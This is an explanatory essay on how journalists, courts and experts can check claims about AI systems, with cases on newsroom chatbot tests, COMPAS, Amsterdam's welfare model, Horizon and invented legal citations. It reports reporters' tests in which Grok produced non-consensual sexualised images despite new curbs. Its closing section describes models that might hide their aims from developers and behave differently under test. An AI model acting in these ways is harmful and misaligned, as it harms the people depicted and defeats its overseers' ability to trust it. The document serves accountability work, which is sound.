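The operators replied that every developer could submit more models, so one that submitted fewer was not being treated unfairly. This answers the complaint about unequal treatment but not the statistical problem, which is that a reader who sees one score doesn't know how many others the developer discarded. A public log of every entry would provide that number.

### Would proof of personhood help?

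A site could limit each human to one vote by asking for proof of personhood. An issuer checks that the applicant is a living person who has not enrolled before, and gives her a secret credential. When she visits a site, her software combines the credential with the site's name to produce a pseudonym. It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential, without revealing which one. If she returns, the site receives the same pseudonym and refuses a second vote. Another site receives a different pseudonym, so the two can't combine their records of her.

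The site could also publish the pseudonyms and proofs beside the votes. Anyone could then confirm that every vote came from a valid credential and that no credential was used twice, which is close to what eligibility verifiability requires. The weak point is enrolment, which depends on an honest issuer, just as Civitas depended on honest registrars. A dishonest issuer could invent people and vote in their names, and outsiders would see nothing wrong.

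People also give up the most privacy when they enrol. To recognise someone who applies twice, the issuer needs something about her that she can't easily change. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting this data. World says it doesn't keep the images, but the people it scans mostly have to take this on trust. Someone whose iris data is stolen can't replace it as she could a password. Using government identity documents instead avoids the scan, but excludes people who have none and may let the state learn who enrolled.

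That is a lot to ask of people who only want to vote on chatbots. Requiring an account with a phone number would be easier on honest visitors and would make a thousand false votes more expensive, though it would not stop a determined cheat. An operator could also pay a smaller panel of people whose identities it has checked, as polling companies do, and publish their ranking next to the public one. A large gap between the two rankings would be a reason to investigate.

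Even with perfect proof of personhood, a developer with 5,000 employees could manipulate the results by encouraging all of them to vote for its model. Each would be a real person voting once, so every vote would be eligible unless the site barred employees from voting for their company's model.

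## What can journalists establish from outside?

Journalists can test an AI system for readers who lack the time or skill to do it, but they usually have no more right to see inside it than those readers do. What they can establish depends on the access they get.

| Access | What a story can claim | What the company may answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a public product | The system did this in a certain share of attempts | The prompts were unusual, or the company has since fixed the fault |
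| Collecting records from many users | This happened to real people | Those users are not typical |
| Obtaining documents, data or code | The system follows a certain rule, or treats some groups differently | The reporters made a mistake or chose the wrong measure |

### News answers in 14 languages

One of the largest newsroom tests of chatbots used only public products. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised it with the BBC and published the results as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the test, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and the organisers did not pick them to provoke mistakes. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where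 possible.

271 journalists scored 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. They rated each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it attributed to the broadcaster opinions that its reporting did not contain. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Project teams then checked every significant issue. This would remove unfounded complaints but would not find errors that the first journalist missed.

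| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the counts in the study's appendix and excludes misquotations. Including them brings the total to 20%. Gemini had by far the worst overall score but the fewest significant factual inaccuracies. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34% instead of 45%. Even an entirely true answer counted as a significant failure if it gave no source. The scores therefore don't fully support a headline such as Reuters' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

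The companies could also object that the broadcasters have an interest in the result. The EBU (2025) was pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and digital services, and the journalists were partly judging how the assistants treated their own organisations' work. Hiding the assistants' names stops journalists from favouring one over another, but they could still be biased against all of them. On the other hand, broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their websites lifted those blocks for the test, which probably helped the assistants.

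The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier, and the share of its own answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 repeat appears to have come out. In July 2026 the EBU was still using the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures describe answers from May and June 2025, and OpenAI had replaced the model behind ChatGPT before the report appeared.

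### How the questions and scoring affect the result

Other organisations have tested newer chatbots on the news, and the results have varied widely. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. They report in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) that the best systems got more than 90% right. When the researchers added one false detail to each question, Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 only 19%.

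A test's results depend as much on the scoring rule as on the questions. The company Forum AI tested four chatbots in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error. Most of the failures therefore depend on what Forum AI counts as bias or a poor source. AI judges scored the answers and, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time.

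A newsroom can make its rule simple enough for readers to apply. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed that the story was true ("why did this happen?"). NPR then asked of each answer:

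1. Did it begin with the right answer, or by challenging the false premise?
2. Did it accurately analyse the claim or its source at any point?
3. Did it reach the correct conclusion?

NPR counted a response as a successful debunking if the answer to all three questions was yes, and the six chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this response as a success, and readers who think a late warning is enough can see exactly where they disagree with NPR.

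NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines and found that false stories went unchallenged more often in the search results than in the chatbots' answers. Without that comparison, readers would not know whether people would be better off avoiding chatbots for such questions.

### Testing Grok's new restrictions

Repeated prompting works best for checking whether a system still does something its provider has promised to stop. In January 2026 the social media company X restricted image generation by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, after it produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of women, and some of children, without their consent. Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, told Grok that the subjects had not consented, and asked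 for sexualised or humiliating versions. The counts below are from The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

| | January 14–16 | January 27–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Grok produced a sexualised image | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. They tried the same or nearly the same prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all refused. Those refusals are a good answer to the objection that such prompts would get past any chatbot's safeguards.

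Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second batch came from a change to Grok or from chance. xAI, the company that makes Grok, did not explain the drop and repeatedly sent Reuters the reply "Legacy Media Lies." If nothing had changed, a gap this large would still occur at least one time in ten, so the drop is weak evidence that xAI had fixed anything.

The test shows that Grok often complied after X announced the restrictions. It does not show that X broke its promise, because X had mainly promised to block such images in public posts, and Reuters found that Grok's public account produced fewer of them than before. The test also cannot show how often ordinary users make such requests.

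### Records from many users

Reporters need records of real use to find out how many people a fault affects. Grok answered requests publicly on X, so anyone could count them. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* found at least 21 cases in which Grok fully complied with requests for revealing pictures. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* mentions a far larger analysis, reported by Bloomberg, which found that Grok produced up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour on one day in late December.

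The first figure is a minimum. The second is a peak and depends on what the analyst counted as sexualised. Either figure refutes a claim that such images were never made, but neither gives the share of requests that Grok granted.

Most chatbot conversations are private, so reporters would have to ask users to donate theirs. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to volunteer, so the company can reply that the volunteers are unusual. A reporter could reduce this problem by recruiting people before anything goes wrong and collecting all their conversations, but that takes longer and intrudes more on their privacy.

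### Agreeing on the numbers in the COMPAS dispute

Official records can show how a system treats everyone it scores, even when its formula is secret. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica used such records to examine COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It obtained the scores of 18,610 people from a Florida sheriff's office through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records.

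ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares black and white defendants who were not charged with a new crime in the two years after COMPAS scored them. COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants in this group as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that made COMPAS, objected that this comparison ignored the difference in reoffending rates between the races. Its *Response to ProPublica* argued that the scores predicted equally well for both. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Of the defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of the black ones and 59% of the white ones reoffended.

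Some invented defendants show how both sides can be right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk, and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Rated high risk, but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| **Share of high-risk ratings that are wrong** | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| **Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk** | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

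A judge who sees a high-risk rating will find it wrong equally often in both groups. But someone in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get that rating as someone like her in group B. The two error measures are connected:

share of non-reoffenders rated high risk = *r*/(1 − *r*) × *w*/(1 − *w*) × *c*

Here *r* is the share of the group who reoffend, *w* is the share of high-risk ratings that are wrong, and *c* is the share of reoffenders who are rated high risk. In both groups *w* is one third and *c* is 80%. The formula gives 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% for group A and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10% for group B, and the whole difference comes from *r*. An imperfect program can equalise the second measure only by changing *w* or *c* for one of the groups. In ProPublica's data, *r* was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones.

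Northpointe's measure is useful to a judge who wants to know what a rating means, while ProPublica's is useful to a defendant worried about being rated wrongly, and more data would not settle which to use. The reoffending rates are also open to dispute because they count charges rather than crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in these rates comes from policing.

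ProPublica published the data behind *Machine Bias*, its investigation of the COMPAS program, so others could check its work. Downey's *Predicting Crime* shows readers how to replicate the results from a file with one row for each of 7,214 defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a data-processing error in the files ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Nobody could check COMPAS itself in the same way. According to *Machine Bias*, Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, described the basics of its formula but kept the calculations secret, so the reporters could show who received wrong ratings but not why.

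### Inside Amsterdam's welfare model

Reporters in the Netherlands had much better access. Amsterdam had built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city claimed in the government's register of algorithms that the model treated almost all groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff did. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw asked for the records and published their investigation in 2025.

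Amsterdam gave reporters the code and documents for its welfare fraud model right away. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model used 15 facts about each applicant and flagged anyone whose score exceeded 0.56. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the city ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back totals. These showed how many people the model had flagged correctly and incorrectly, by characteristics such as gender, age and nationality, before and after the city tried to remove bias.

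From the totals, the reporters could calculate any measure of fairness they liked. The original model gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

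The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second row as its test, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then gave some past cases more weight when training the model, which almost closed the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. But the gap in the last row grew, and so did the difference between full-time parents and other people on one measure.

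In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on real applications for three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that were justified barely changed. The city ended the project that November. The trial undermined the claim that the model judged applications better than staff. The claim about equal treatment was harder to test because the model had replaced the staff's first screening, so there was nothing to compare it with.

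The city still had to decide which row mattered most and which groups to protect, because no calculation could make those judgments. It admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. Some people objected to the whole idea. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, was astonished that it wanted an algorithm to evaluate every applicant, according to the story as republished by the Pulitzer Center.

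The reporters also had to trust the city's totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that officials had altered them, and the totals largely matched internal reports. But the city could not fully reproduce its own results when it repeated parts of its analysis. In Rotterdam, by contrast, Lighthouse Reports (2023) spent more than a year seeking access and eventually got enough to examine the workings of a similar model and all 315 of its inputs.

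### Limits on testing from outside

Few companies disclose as much as Amsterdam did. When Amnesty International researched Danish welfare systems, the contractor NNIT withheld details of its agreements because of confidentiality obligations, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Public records laws generally cover government bodies, so they help reporters only when a public body uses the system or holds its records. A court can sometimes order a company to disclose more.

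When reporters can only send prompts, the company can fix the answers they complain about without fixing the underlying fault. After NPR showed Microsoft the searches on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, those searches stopped producing a summary. That change doesn't show whether similar searches still fail. Reporters can check for this by withholding some of their prompts. If they find 20 failures, they can show the company ten and later repeat all 20 prompts. If only the ten disclosed failures are gone, the company has probably patched those prompts without fixing the fault.

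Companies also complain that testers choose prompts to cause failures. Google told NPR that its questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. That is a fair objection to a claim about everyday accuracy, but not to the claim that a chatbot repeats propaganda when asked about it. Testers can weaken the objection by using real searches, as the EBU and BBC did, or by pairing neutral and leading questions.

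Terms of service often restrict automated testing, so a newsroom that sends thousands of prompts with a script may lose its account or face a legal claim. NPR and NewsGuard entered their questions by hand and collected 180 chatbot answers. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a test of that size has a more than 80% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 1,000 requests. Some tests could also be illegal. In Britain, people can be prosecuted for creating sexualised images of someone without consent. The Reuters reporters used pictures of themselves and did not ask for nudity.

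Many newsrooms will need a statistician. The 2,709 answers in the EBU and BBC study, for example, all respond to the same 30 questions in different languages, so they are not independent tests. One badly worded question could affect about 90 answers.

### What a newsroom should publish

Readers can check a story about prompting an AI system only if the newsroom publishes every prompt, including those that revealed no problem. If reporters tried 500 prompts and print only the five where the system failed, readers need to know about the other 495. They also need the date of each test and the records needed to recompute a company's own score, such as the full answers and the scoring rule. The newsroom should say who scored the answers and whether they knew which company's product they were judging.

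Chatbots' answers vary, so a reader who repeats a journalist's prompt and gets a better answer has not refuted the story. Newsrooms can account for this variation by asking the same questions repeatedly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It published the 22 questions it had scored by hand, along with the answers it considered correct, so anyone can judge whether the standard was fair.

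A newsroom can publish the code behind a data-based story and as much of the data as privacy allows. Lighthouse Reports put its code and the city's totals online, so readers can ask anyone with the skill to recalculate the fairness measures.

Readers also have to trust that a newsroom has not invented or edited the answers it publishes. Screenshots are easy to fake. A public link to the conversation, if the chatbot offers one, is better evidence because the provider hosts the copy. Two newsrooms can run the same prompts separately and compare results before either publishes, so that readers don't have to rely on one newsroom's word.

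## What can a court establish?

A person who notices an AI system making a mistake is usually alone at the time. To get compensation, or even a correction, she has to convince people who did not see her screen, and the company can say she made it up.

### Evidence that other people can see

*Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) describes a voter who touches candidate A's name and gets a ballot printed for candidate B. She knows the machine is at fault but can't prove it, because nobody else saw, or should have seen, which name she touched. Officials can't just take her word for it, because if they threw out results whenever voters complained, a few liars could overturn an honest election.

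Rivest's software independence requires that no software fault can cause an undetectable error in an election's outcome. Appel and colleagues object that this leaves open who has to detect the error and how that person can prove it. They add two requirements. A voting system is *contestable* if it can produce public evidence that an outcome is untrustworthy whenever a software fault has made that outcome wrong. It is *defensible* if, whenever the reported outcome is right, officials can produce convincing public evidence of that, even if some software malfunctioned. Without defensibility, officials can't refute claims of fraud after an honest election.

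Paper ballots that voters mark by hand can meet both requirements, provided officials can show that nobody tampered with them. If a scanner miscounts the ballots, a recount in front of witnesses will reveal it. If the scanner was right, officials can confirm the winner from a random sample. To limit the chance of missing a wrong outcome to 5%, the number of ballots they need to examine is about 7 divided by the winner's margin, which is 70 ballots for a margin of 10% and 700 for a margin of 1%. The same audit of machine-printed ballots would confirm only that the scanner had read the printouts correctly.

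A chatbot fails both requirements if the user has only a screenshot, which is easy to fake. The company can't publicly disprove a fake one either, because its only evidence is a log it controls. Better records would reduce these disputes.

| Record of the conversation | What the other side can still say |
|---|---|
| User's screenshot | The user edited it or left out earlier messages |
| Provider's log | The provider altered it or deleted part of it |
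| Transcript signed by the provider | The user provoked the answer, or it was a rare mistake |

A signed transcript would work much like a content credential. The provider's server would sign a fingerprint of the whole conversation, including the date and model version, and the user would keep the signature with the text. The signature would reveal any change the user made to the text and keep the provider from denying that it sent the answer. If every genuine answer were signed, the provider could also protect itself from invented complaints by asking accusers for the signature.

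The user's software would have to reject unsigned answers automatically, since few people in the Swiss-style voting experiments noticed a missing check. Signing would also weaken privacy, because someone who stole and published an embarrassing transcript could prove it was real.

### What courts can demand

Providers keep logs that could settle many arguments over screenshots, but users and reporters can rarely force providers to hand them over. A court can order a party to disclose documents, logs or code, and can punish it for refusing or for destroying them.

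Witnesses in court testify under oath and risk prosecution if they lie, and the other side's lawyers can question them. An engineer who testifies that a system is accurate may have to explain what she tested, how often the system failed and which results she left out. Each side can also hire an expert to examine the same material, so parties who can't judge it themselves can rely on someone they chose. Courts often restrict who may see a company's logs or code, so the public usually has to rely on what the witnesses and the judge report.

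### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles to train models and for reproducing them in answers. Other news organisations brought similar claims. The publishers wanted records of ChatGPT's answers to real users to find out how often it reproduced their work.

*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (Wang, 2025), issued by the magistrate judge handling disclosure, required OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to delete and those that privacy laws required it to delete. The duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025.

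The publishers then sought a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI argued that disclosure would invade its users' privacy and proposed to search the logs itself for conversations involving the publishers, instead of handing over the whole sample. Judge Wang rejected the search proposal, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders and rejected the privacy argument, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

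The privacy objection has some force. The people in the sample are not parties to the lawsuit, and removing their names does not remove everything they typed about their health or families. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, so users can't count on the protection that covers talks with a lawyer. But if OpenAI had run the search, the publishers would have had to trust its choice of search terms. A search for a newspaper's name, for example, would miss an answer that copied an article without naming the newspaper.

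A random sample of this size can measure even rare events. Suppose ChatGPT reproduced a long passage from the publishers' articles in one conversation in 100,000. The sample would contain about 200 such conversations, and usually between 170 and 230. If experts found none, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 6.7 million. OpenAI could not object that the publishers had chosen unusual prompts, as it could if they had typed the prompts themselves.

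The sample can still mislead. According to Judge Wang's order, OpenAI said it had not retained a "fraction" of conversations. If people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls deleted their conversations more often than others did, the surviving logs would understate the copying. OpenAI also introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, so a low rate of copying after that date would be weak evidence of what the model did without the filter.

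In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the filter, along with parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A journal may contain evidence of what executives knew or intended, which prompting could not reveal. Whether the copying was lawful is a legal question that neither the logs nor the journal can settle.

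### How judges screen evidence from machines

Judges have to decide whether a jury may hear technical evidence that the judges themselves may not fully understand. In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. An expert who used an AI system has to justify relying on it.

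The rule doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who presents a face recognition match but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the May 2026 draft, a party offering such evidence would have to pass the Rule 702 tests, warn the other side in advance, and ordinarily bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. An explanatory note suggests what judges should consider:

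- whether the training data represent the kind of people involved in the case
- whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce the result
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to it
- whether the opposing side has learned enough about how it works

A judge can ask these questions without being able to build or repair the system, but usually needs experts to answer them. The note recommends that, in most cases, courts exclude results that nobody can explain, though it would let an expert overcome this with evidence such as validation studies showing a low error rate. Because lawyers can't cross-examine a machine, the note also suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

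The draft is unlikely to become law soon. An earlier version was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and many people thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. They also disagreed about whether to require an expert every time. The committee revised the rule in May but did not put it forward, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that it could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

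The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed a different solution. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No rule directly prevents this, although the hearsay rule would generally stop the officer from repeating what another person had said. Bellin would extend that rule to statements by AI and use its existing framework to decide which ones to admit. The committee thinks hearsay is a poor fit, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and an AI cannot be cross-examined. Bellin's proposal would at least stop the officer from presenting ChatGPT's opinion without further justification. But a court deciding whether to admit a face recognition match would still need to know how often the program is wrong.

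Screenshots are much easier to get admitted as evidence. A judge normally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the screenshot genuine, and testimony from the person who took it can meet that standard. A company can't get it excluded just by pointing out that screenshots are easy to fake. Furman's report cites a 2019 case in which an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case.

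The committee has also drafted a rule for deepfakes, which it is holding in reserve. Someone who alleges that AI fabricated an item would first have to present evidence of this. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee has not proposed adopting the rule, partly because only 15 judges in a survey said they had dealt with the problem.

### The presumption that computers work

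Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal case in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly, as Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. Parliament then repealed that requirement. Courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

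This presumption helped the Post Office prosecute sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches. Faults in its Horizon accounting software made money appear to be missing from those branches. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. In the previous 11 years there were 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996. An Act of Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions in May 2024.

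The figures amount to about 53 convictions a year, compared with eight a year previously. The rise was a reason to suspect the software, but a court trying one sub-postmaster would not normally see these figures.

A defendant could challenge the presumption, but only with evidence. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that this evidence was unlikely to be available without access to the system. If Horizon reported that £5,000 was missing from a branch, the sub-postmaster would need Horizon's error records, or evidence that other branches had the same problem, to show that the software was wrong. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held that information. A defendant who couldn't name a specific fault would find it hard to argue for access to the records that might reveal one.

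The government has argued that the presumption was not the main cause of the injustices. DIGIT reports the government's view that they came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. The dates give this some support, because the convictions began in 1999, when prosecutors still had to show that their computers worked. But a prosecutor who has to demonstrate reliability must at least produce something the defence can question, while the presumption allowed prosecutors to leave the subject out.

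Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence on the subject in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed that prosecutors should have to offer a reasonable demonstration that the hardware and software they rely on are reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March the House of Lords debated a later version that would have abolished the presumption and required court rules to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence (Parallel Parliament).

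The speeches in that debate suggest that the government preferred to change the courts' procedural rules. One peer complained that its plan would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Another, Baroness Kidron, asked how people could contest such evidence without proper access to the system that produced it, according to Parallel Parliament.

Ministry officials worry about delays if prosecutors have to prove that every device was working, since a single case may include phone records, card payments and time stamps from several cameras. One solution would be to treat ordinary messages differently from conclusions that software generates, a distinction the government has raised. A text message shows what someone wrote, but a reported £5,000 shortfall is the result of a calculation that may be wrong.

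### Invented citations

Courts can catch one common AI error, the citation of nonexistent cases, without an outside expert. In 2023 a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since built a database of court decisions involving such material, which contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British count by the barrister Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

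The number of cases appears to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had found 117 in the fourth quarter by November 23, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Recent figures may rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models, and thinks there are not that many cases given how widely people use AI. But his database can include only errors that somebody noticed.

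Anyone can check for invented cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free search page, run by the non-profit Free Law Project, that takes users from a citation to the case. The project also lets software check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Charlotin offers his own automated checker in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

Invented citations still reach courts because the people filing them skip this check. Most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, who may use AI because they can't get a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Some lawyers may trust legal research products, which look up documents before answering, but the answers still need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates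 of 17% to 33% in such tools, though newer versions may do better.

Errors can also enter a brief when AI revises it, so anyone who checked the draft beforehand has to check it again. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. When the other side complained about invented quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Searching for the case names would not have exposed those descriptions as false, because the cases were real.

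Hicks distinguishes four kinds of mistake, which need increasingly expert checks.

| Mistake in the brief | What catches it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking it up | Anyone |
| The case does not support the argument | Reading it carefully | Usually someone with legal training |
| Another court has overturned the case | A service that tracks later rulings | Mostly paying subscribers |
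| The brief concedes a point it should contest | Knowledge of the client and the dispute | The client's own lawyer |

Courts have an advantage over most readers of AI answers, because the opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes and a judge to report them to. This works less well when the opponent can't afford a lawyer. It also does little to catch needless concessions, since an opponent who benefits from one has no reason to point it out. As AI models invent fewer cases, the mistakes that remain may be harder for courts to catch.

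### What a verdict covers

A verdict decides a dispute between particular parties about particular events. In most civil cases the claimant only has to show that her account is more likely true than not, so a court can properly rule for her even if it thinks there is a 40% chance she is wrong.

Suppose a court finds that a chatbot told a patient to take five times the correct dose of a drug and that following this advice harmed her. The verdict would establish that the system gave that answer once, but not how often it does so or whether the current version still would. If the company won because the patient couldn't prove that the dose had caused her illness, the chatbot might still be giving other people the same advice. A settlement may leave the facts unresolved. Anthropic's settlement with authors, for example, left open whether it had trained Claude on pirated books.

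Repeated verdicts don't necessarily provide stronger evidence about a system than a single verdict. A court that presumed the Horizon software was working had not tested it, so its verdict was no evidence that Horizon was reliable. Someone who saw hundreds of Horizon convictions might have wrongly concluded that courts had tested the software hundreds of times.

A court can examine a system as a whole if the parties make that the issue. More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office in the civil courts. Mayer Brown notes that no presumption had replaced the old rule on computer evidence in those courts. Experts from both sides had access to Horizon's error records. After hearing from them, the judge ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts. He assessed successive versions of the software separately and found the latest far more reliable than the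 first.

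## Which claims have to rest on experts, and how can others judge them?

The judge who examined Horizon could rely on experts who had seen its error records. Outsiders can't send in their own expert to check some claims about AI, and even an expert wouldn't know how to test others. In both cases, the public has to decide whom to believe.

### Four claims that outsiders cannot check

If an honest expert with full access to a company's models, records and staff could settle a question, outsiders lack only access. Otherwise, the science needed to answer it is missing too.

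| Claim | Why outsiders can't check it | Could the expert settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't help anyone build a weapon | The test itself is dangerous | Largely |
| Nobody has stolen the model's files | The defences are secret | Largely |
| No serious incident has happened inside the company | The company holds the logs | Largely |
| The model has no hidden aims | Nobody has a reliable test | No |

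To find out whether a model can help build a weapon, testers have to ask it to do so and judge whether its instructions would work. Publishing the results would spread those instructions. Companies also restrict who can run such tests. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Even an expert with full access can more easily show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, because a failed attempt might have succeeded with a better prompt.

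A thief who copies a model's files leaves the originals in place, so the company may never notice. An outsider who tested the company's defences without permission would break the law, and a company that described its defences in detail would help thieves. Hired specialists can attack with permission, but if they fail, someone else might still get in.

Hidden aims are goals that a model pursues while concealing them from its developers. They are hard to detect even though the developers have the model's weights and can run any test they like. The developers don't know how to read a model's aims from its weights, and its behaviour in a test may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

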